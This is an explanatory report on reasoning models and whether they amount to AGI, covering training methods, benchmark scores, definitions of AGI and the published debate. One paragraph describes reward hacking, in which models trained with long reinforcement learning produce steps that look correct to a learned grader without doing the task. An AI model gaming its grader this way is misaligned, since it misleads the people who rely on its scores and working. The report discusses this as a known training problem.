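# Have reasoning models reached artificial general intelligence, and should we say that they think?

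## What reasoning models are and what is in dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with broad cognitive ability at about human level. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that a similar announcement by Nvidia's chief executive came with "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities.

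Astra is one of the systems that companies sell as reasoning models. A reasoning model is a large language model (LLM) trained to produce a long stretch of text before its answer. The name came from the labs, and it isn't evidence of whether the systems reason. Much of the argument over whether they do depends on what the labs do and don't reward during training.

### How a reasoning model is made

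An LLM is a neural network, in effect a huge adjustable mathematical function, that works on tokens: chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During pre-training, engineers run it over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its parameters (the numbers that fix what it outputs) so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, the quantity they push down is

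$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Software generates text by drawing one token from the network's probabilities, adding it to the end of the input and running the network again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

A network that has only been pre-trained continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. In instruction tuning, engineers train the network further on requests paired with good responses, using the same next-token objective, so that it answers instead. They usually then train it on people's preferences between responses. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against calling the models' output "thinking", treat all of this as standard by now and place the stage specific to reasoning models after it.

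That last stage is reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own outputs instead of on examples to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek described it in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, skipped instruction tuning and went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its working between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program then gave one reward for a correct answer and a second, of equal weight, for keeping to the format. It checked the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one and ran code against test cases.

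For each question DeepSeek drew sixteen responses and compared them with each other. If response $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its "advantage" was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose four of the sixteen responses end in the right answer and all sixteen keep to the format, so that the format reward cancels out. Counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the four right responses more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. It caps the credit given for a shift in probability and includes a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model. If all sixteen responses are right, or all are wrong, every numerator is zero and the question gives no signal, so the useful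 questions are those the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, with 32 questions in each.

That arithmetic does not depend on what the working contains. A response that makes a false step but recovers by luck and ends in the right number gets the same 1.7 as a clean derivation. A derivation that is correct until a slip in its last line makes the answer wrong gets −0.6. Researchers call the text before the answer the chain of thought, or more neutrally the intermediate tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that most training of this type rewards only the accuracy of the solution. They write that updating on checked answers comes "with no guarantees of trace correctness".

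DeepSeek could also have graded the steps, as other groups had done with process reward models, which are networks that score each line of working. It chose not to use any learned grader for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models trained with long reinforcement learning find ways to score well with such a grader without doing the task well, a failure known as reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one form of this, in which a model can learn to produce steps that look correct to the grader but aren't. DeepSeek also suspected that making the model follow human patterns of working would keep it from finding better ones.

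So the reward usually ignores the intermediate tokens, though there are exceptions, including a few in R1, the successor to R1-Zero. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable working, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. Late in training, a learned safety grader scored the whole response, including the working, while the helpfulness grader scored only the final summary. These additions affect how the working reads and whether it contains anything harmful, but none of the added rewards depends on whether one step follows from the step before.

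How far this applies to other companies' models is less certain. When OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it described a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but did not publish the reward. OpenAI wrote that it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or user preferences, because it wanted to be able to monitor that text unaltered.

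Training raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer during training, though DeepSeek did not reward length. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to use more "thinking time", but Kambhampati and colleagues dispute that interpretation.

### More computation at answer time

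Reinforcement learning changes the model once, before anyone uses it. Reasoning models also use more computation on each question, and they can do this in several ways.

The simplest way for a model to use more computation is to produce a longer output. A standard LLM does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so a model that answers in one token has had only one pass through the network. To add 47 + 38 + 29 + 56, a model can produce "170" at once, or it can produce 85, then 114, then 170. In the second case, each pass has the earlier results in its input, and each step adds only two numbers. This is the intuitive account of why longer outputs help, but Kambhampati and colleagues, who agree that they help, regard the reasons as unclear.

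Another way is to run the model several times and choose among the answers. If five runs at the same sum give 170, 160, 170, 180 and 170, a majority vote returns the correct answer, 170, although two runs went wrong. If each run is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time. But if each run is right only 40% of the time and the wrong runs all give the same answer, a vote over five lowers accuracy to 32%. Runs could plausibly share an error like this, since they come from one model and a dropped carry can recur.

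A reliable checker does much better than a vote because it needs only one right answer among the candidates. If each run is right 60% of the time, five runs contain at least one right answer 99% of the time, and even at 40% they do so 92% of the time. Sums are easy to check, but nobody has a checker that reliable for a legal memo or a business plan, so the selection there is only as good as the method used to score the candidates.

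Published results also show that a model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how its answers are selected. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Voting raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%. The differences were larger in OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training on programming would have averaged 156 points by submitting 50 of its candidate programs per problem at random. The same model scored 213 by selecting which 50 to submit, and 362, above the gold-medal line, when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the method of selection.

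Both halves of the recipe use a checker. Sampling many responses and keeping those that pass a check requires the checker at answer time. Reinforcement learning on checked answers uses it beforehand and, as Kambhampati and colleagues put it, compiles the checker's signal into the parameters, so the finished model is more likely to produce a passing answer when no checker is available.

### From o1 to the models of December 2026

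OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024. It solved 74% of a set of AIME math problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also published two curves showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. It hid the raw intermediate tokens and gave users a model-written summary instead, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which showed its intermediate tokens in full, and published its training method. For this reason, much of the outside research on reasoning models uses R1 or related models, which are old by late 2026. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still do not show their models' intermediate tokens.

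Within a year the technique had become an option users could select. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* reported that OpenAI sold GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in versions called Instant, Thinking and Pro. GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, 2026. Pre-training, the older kind of training, had also advanced. An OpenAI vice president told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that Astra was the company's first model with pre-training on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site. Not all of the differences between o1 and Astra can therefore be credited to reinforcement learning.

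Anthropic upgraded its strongest models on November 9 to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anthropic still recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks. Google added Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. OpenAI's newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra, for hard projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work. In early December, the AI newsletter thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, though its author still mostly used Opus 5.5.

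Customers can now set how much computation a model uses to answer. Neon has four "thinking levels", from low to extra-high, which Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes as a way to "dial intelligence and token spend" to the job. The runs that use the most computation involve many copies of a model working at once. Mediasat reports that in one Anthropic engineer's experiment, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder.

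The other change is that newer models can get better results with shorter outputs, whereas in early 2025 better results came with longer ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes lower token use. On the company's in-house test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra with 22% fewer output tokens. (That count may include the answers as well as the intermediate tokens, so we can't tell which of them shrank.) TechRepublic's report on GPT-6 Astra's launch noted that more capable models can solve harder problems with fewer language tokens, or sometimes none. If that continues, the visible working that people argue about will keep shrinking.

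### Three questions that people run together

We can ask what these systems can do, how they do it, and which words describe that fairly. Tests of a model's output give evidence of its ability but much less evidence of its process. To study the process, researchers have to look inside the network, or change the problem or the training and see what else changes. The choice of words depends on both ability and process, and also on what "reasoning" or "thinking" means when we say it of people, which we can't learn from experiments on a model.

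People often mix measurable descriptions of a model with mental ones. OpenAI wrote of o1 that its performance improves with "more time spent thinking (test-time compute)". Engineers can measure test-time compute, but "thinking" describes a mental activity. A reader can accept that performance improves with more compute without accepting that the model thinks. Valerio Capraro, who has written with Marcus against the claim that AGI is here, argues in a post summarized in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) that entirely different processes can produce the same output. For example, a model that answers "170" may have carried out an addition or reproduced a line from its training text.

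Knowing what a model can do may still leave much open, as a passage in DeepSeek's paper shows. Partway through its training, R1-Zero was working on the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. It squared both sides, rearranged, reached a fourth-degree equation, produced "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and then started again. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model "learns to rethink" and reported a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait" during training.

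It is not in dispute that R1-Zero got better at such problems, as its AIME scores show. Whether the restart helped is a separate question. Counting the word "wait" only describes the text. To learn whether such passages help, one would have to remove them and see whether the answers got worse. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" marks a sudden change of inner state, whereas the model's next pass differs from the last only by one more token in its input. This objection seems slightly weaker than it sounds, because everything the model produces afterwards depends on that input, and one token can change what follows. But it is enough to show that the word "aha" is not evidence of a realization. Even if someone established exactly what the passage contributed, people could still disagree about whether "rethink" was the right verb for it.

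Marcus's reaction to Astra separates ability, process and the label AGI. On ability, he wrote in a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". On process, he was pleased that Astra, as he understood it, builds and manipulates explicit symbolic models of the world in some of its most impressive work. He still rejects the label AGI.

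Part of the dispute is whether words for mental life, such as "thinks" or "understands", apply to models. From here on, this report uses those words only when describing someone's view. Otherwise, it describes models as producing text, solving problems and answering questions, where "solving" a problem means only producing a correct solution.

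## Definitions of AGI and the argument that it has already arrived

Marcus and Brockman are looking at the same model and mostly the same published results, so at least part of their disagreement over Astra must be about what "AGI" means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an association that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, notes that Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold when he made his claim. Neither did Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who announced a few days later that AGI had arrived. The association adds that researchers have never agreed on an empirical test.

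Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, recounts that in 2001 a group of researchers planning a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to cover everything from chess programs to spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A few years later, the group learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military automation and the risks of new technology, but almost nobody had noticed.

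### What the main definitions measure

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition in 2007. They call the quantity universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is an agent, meaning any system that receives observations and chooses actions. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $\mu$ is one of them. It could be a maze, a board game or a conversation, as long as it returns rewards. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest program is 10 bits long for one environment and 20 bits long for another, their weights are about one in a thousand and one in a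 million. Perfect play in the simpler environment adds about a thousand times as much to the score as perfect play in the other.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes this definition as focused on capability and agnostic about implementation. It scores an agent only on the rewards it earns. The definition has two drawbacks as a test for AGI. Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute $K(\mu)$ for every environment. The formula also defines what it means for one agent to be more intelligent than another, but it doesn't specify a human-level score or any other threshold for AGI.

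Most definitions of AGI don't specify how much weight each task gets, though the weights can greatly change a model's score. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim to AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. Suppose a model completes 95% of short office tasks but only 20% of tasks that depend on remembering weeks of earlier work. If short tasks make up 90% of the mix, the model succeeds 87.5% of the time. If they make up half, the same model succeeds 57.5% of the time. Defining AGI as "human-level" doesn't solve this problem, because people differ enormously and there is no standard list of tasks on which to compare them.

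Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible system. I don't think this matters much in practice, because engineers need to test particular models to a reasonable degree of confidence, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by the skills it has. With enough practice data, a developer can raise a program's skill at almost any known task, so a high score may mostly reflect the practice. If one player masters a new card game after ten rounds and another reaches the same level after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The definition is hard to apply to an LLM because someone has to decide how much of its training text counts as practice. ARC-AGI-3,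 the latest version of the benchmark, is meant to avoid this problem by using unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it tests whether a system can explore an environment, model how it works, set goals, and plan and carry out the steps to reach them.

OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must therefore do many kinds of work well without a person directing each action. The word "most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. If the work includes nursing and plumbing, no language model comes close to meeting the definition. OpenAI also relies less on the word AGI than it once did. Huxiu reports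 that the company's contract with Microsoft now has a fixed term instead of a clause triggered by AGI, and that at Astra's launch Brockman described AGI as more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

Other researchers have replaced the single threshold with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (2023), from Google DeepMind, rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do, and treats autonomy as a further attribute. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, and a system at the highest level outperforms everyone. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that DeepMind put frontier models at Emerging AGI, while most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to Competent. *Levels of AGI* could therefore be cited accurately both for and against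 the claim that AGI exists.

### Ten abilities and a total

The most detailed definition of AGI, from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025), is AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores a system on ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Graders give the system tasks adapted from human tests, such as recalling a story after a delay or mentally folding a shape.

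They scored two OpenAI models, both now superseded:

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
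| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. A system that scored perfectly on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would total 90%. That sounds close to AGI, but the system couldn't learn a colleague's preferences or remember yesterday's meeting. Developers can partly make up for this by putting past documents into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

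*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes to change the arithmetic instead, by varying how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Writing $s_i$ for the score on ability $i$, between 0 and 1, one can calculate

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and the forgetful system gets 90%. With $p = 1/2$ it gets 81%, GPT-5 falls from 57% to 49%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 15%. As $p$ approaches zero, the overall score approaches zero if any single ability scores zero. That seems too harsh, because a deaf person might score close to zero on auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence. Some abilities matter more than others, and we can't find out which by weighting them equally or changing the exponent.

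### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

To see how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones tested a typical claim that AGI has arrived, which is that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was actually replacing labor. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The comparison with a well-educated adult comes from the psychological definition, but the claim covers only "many" tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require the full range.

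Astra is much stronger than the systems in that exercise, so I go through the definitions again. AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The list also includes ten tasks that Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on, where success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The verdicts below are mine and apply to the September release.

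| Definition or test | GPT-6 Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Not tested | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no pass mark |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Not tested in full | Very efficient on ARC-AGI-3, which covers one family of games |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not met on published results | 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows |
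| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging | Met | Earlier, weaker models already had this rating |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Not tested | Needs a comparison with skilled adults over a wide range of tasks |
| Ten cognitive abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not tested | Published scores stop at GPT-5 |
| Imitation game (Turing) | Not tested on Astra | AGI Society cites earlier GPT models |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not tested | At launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them |

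Astra clearly meets only the least demanding definition of AGI. It hasn't been tested against most of the others, which doesn't mean it fails them. The strongest evidence for Astra is on Chollet's measure. AGI Society reports that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. But ARC Prize itself cautions, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

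The verdict on OpenAI's Charter is the most open to argument, since a 41.4% score without a human score for comparison can't show whether AI or people are better. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd offers the simpler test of whether you'd rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Writing when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, he thought the answer was clearly no. He also rejected the argument that AI already has the raw intelligence and only needs the right software around it, because we don't have AGI until someone builds that software. That reasoning now helps Astra in one case, since existing software that preserves its working between moves raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

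AGI Society also argues that a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on what Astra itself can do, not on the combined best results of a company's systems. Days after Brockman's claim, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it.

Aguilera Briones writes that these definitions describe three different quantities rather than three estimates of one. People who measure different things can keep disagreeing however good the models get. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that AGI isn't here, although Huxiu argues that real AGI would have ended it.

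### The case that AGI is already here

The most prominent academic argument that AGI has already arrived came seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that the LLMs of the time already had general intelligence. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

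Their case starts from an ambiguity in "human-level", which could mean the level of an ordinary adult, an expert, the best person in every field, or humanity as a whole. No individual can do everything humanity can, so if individuals have general intelligence, a machine shouldn't need humanity's full range to have it too. In the university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson explains that they look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

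They then list four things general intelligence does not require. It needn't be perfect, because experts make mistakes, or universal, because no person has mastered every cognitive task. It needn't exceed human ability, because that would be superintelligence, or work the way a human mind does, because the brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture. The last item has weaker support than the others. Intelligent people can be fallible, limited or ordinary, but they all have human brains, so the claim that a different process would work just as well needs a separate argument.

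Their evidence comes in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing had in mind, and for this they can cite an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they did the actual humans. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and that missing the third doesn't count against the models because almost all people miss it too.

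The step from this evidence to general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. We infer a stranger's intelligence the same way, since we can't inspect it directly. When a stranger holds a conversation, fixes a bicycle and follows an argument, a general ability explains all of this better than a separate trick for each. The inference gets stronger as the successes become more varied, but it also depends on how good the other explanations are. Memorization is a much better explanation for an LLM's successes than for a person's. Nobody can memorize a large part of the internet, so a person who answers hard questions in ten fields has probably understood something. An LLM is trained on that much text, which might include questions very similar to the ones it answers.

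Chen and colleagues call this objection the "stochastic parrot" problem, the charge that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Success on such problems would therefore count against the charge. The complaint that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things work, has a similar answer. If having a world model means being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, we can ask an LLM such questions and check its answers. Leon Bergen, one of the four, concedes that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

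They argue that intelligence doesn't require bodily movement, citing Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech without being any less intelligent. But Hawking grew up with a working body, so his example doesn't show that intelligence can develop without one. They also hold that greater autonomy makes a system more important to govern but no more intelligent. This conflicts with OpenAI's Charter, which makes autonomy half of its definition of AGI.

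An earlier version of this argument appeared in October 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" in *Noema*. They argued that the leading chatbots of that year already had the most important parts of AGI, because one model could handle many topics, tasks and languages, including tasks its makers had not planned for. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4, the strongest model of that period, at 27%.

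I think whether this definition sets the bar too low to be interesting depends on why one wants to know. For centuries people had only one example of a mind that could discuss law, write verse and solve equations. If a second kind of thing can do all of these, that matters to philosophy and psychology regardless of its effect on jobs. Olympiad gold medals are also hard to win. But many people are interested in AGI because they expect it to replace workers or run research without supervision, and a system can meet this definition without being able to do either. The system with a 90% score and no long-term memory would probably qualify. Chen and colleagues accept that consequence, since they regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence and not as part of it. Their conclusion also doesn't support Brockman's suggestion that AGI arrived with about this model,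 because they hold that it existed before Astra.

### The reply from the skeptics

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered with a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* accuses Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of "AGI". The three write that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that people with commercial and strategic incentives later weakened it to mean high scores or useful work. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the classic statement of the original meaning.

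Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, the earliest known, already included the criterion that a system be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. This is close to the economic sense that Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat as a later redefinition. People also don't have to keep a term's original meaning forever, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues can fairly ask those who announce that an old goal has been achieved to use its original standard or admit that they have changed it.

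They next argue, as Capraro also does on his own, that very different processes can produce similar behavior. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, and nobody takes that as evidence of flexible reasoning. For LLMs, they cite a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings even when the input included a warning about the uncertainty.

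This argument fits badly with their appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula depends only on the rewards an agent collects. By that definition, an agent that earned high rewards everywhere would be highly intelligent, however strange its internal process. The news study doesn't need a claim about hidden processes either, because the difference showed up in behavior once the researchers looked at the uncertain cases. The study supports the more modest and more useful point that agreement on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee agreement on unusual ones.

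I think the best argument from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is about reliability in unfamiliar situations. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers train on similar material, so the resulting systems can do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the test. The "general" in AGI should at least mean coping with such differences. Chen and colleagues see success on varied problems as evidence of a general ability, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect performance to drop when conditions change. Experimenters can test this part of the dispute by changing the conditions.

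Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years and a finding that few firms report meaningful returns. Both may well be true of a capable technology that companies are slow to adopt. They also wrote, before Astra, that LLMs struggle with long-horizon reasoning and rely heavily on people to set up and correct their work. The claim about long tasks has become outdated fastest, given Fable 5.2's eight-day software project, though one engineer's experiment is little evidence of how reliably models can do this.

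Quattrociocchi and colleagues name three standards for AGI: robustness across environments, reliable generalization to new situations, and autonomous goal-directed behavior. They don't say how much of each would be enough, or on which test, so they could dismiss every impressive result as only a benchmark. Marcus on his own has been more specific, setting a standard of eight tasks out of ten in a bet with Brundage. Forrester complains that Marcus helped write the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and then moved to ten harder tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint has some merit, but Marcus and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024, before the definition came out, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test after Astra did well. Still, his two standards differ, and a system could plausibly score 100% on the definition's ten abilities and fail the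 bet.

Skeptics can state in advance what results would prove them wrong. Bakshi argues that general intelligence depends on requirements at several levels, from computation to social institutions, so no single advance in design can produce it. The paper attaches five predictions to this thesis and gives, for each prediction, a type of benchmark and a result that would refute it.

### The view that AGI is impossible

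Both sides of the *Nature* exchange can agree that a machine might one day have general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that this is impossible. They argue that computers run algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, which keeps evolving and has no stable set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behavior these systems generate, however fast the hardware.

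The formal part of the argument uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic when the average over one long history equals the average over many cases at a single time. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with \$100, wins once and loses once has \$90, and over many rounds almost every player's wealth falls towards zero. The group average is therefore a poor guide to what happens to any one player. They say machine learning relies on new situations following the same distribution as the training data, but human life keeps producing situations that don't, so a low training error doesn't guarantee good performance later.

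A system that learns from the past has no guarantee of coping with a future that differs from it, but it may still cope. People are in the same position, and they manage well enough, though they make plenty of mistakes. Most definitions of AGI require no more than that.

The main theoretical objection to Landgrebe and Smith comes from computability. The brain is a physical system, and according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer (a quantum one, in the strict version) can simulate any finite physical system. If so, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. That is true, but they still have to show that the brain is an exception. They also reply that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody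 could ever obtain. This seems right about copying a brain particle by particle. But they say explicitly that they don't claim a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, so the obstacle is obtaining a model of the brain. That prevents AGI only if copying the brain is the only way to build it, and no lab is trying to build it that way.

Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single history and could not predict an open environment. But a person also has only one history and can't predict an open environment. An exact simulation of a well-educated adult would presumably hold conversations, learn a new job and remember last week as well as that adult does, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by AGI.

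## What lab leaders and skeptics predict, and what surveys show

Landgrebe and Smith are unusual in holding that AGI will never arrive. Most of the public argument is about whether it already has and, if not, when it will. We can already ask people who say it has arrived for their evidence, but until 2028 we can judge a forecast for that year only by the reasons behind it and the forecaster's record.

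### Forecasts from the labs

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", as quoted in ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). He did not say when AGI would arrive or claim that it already had. By mid-2025 he expected it within five years, or by about 2030, and thought it would have surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"*. More recently he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported in September 2026.

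Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AGI would probably arrive within a few years, possibly by 2027, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that he also predicted there that AI would handle most software engineering from end to end within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. The head of Anthropic's programming tool said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but software engineering also includes deciding what to build, checking that it works and fixing it when it breaks. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI predicted in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

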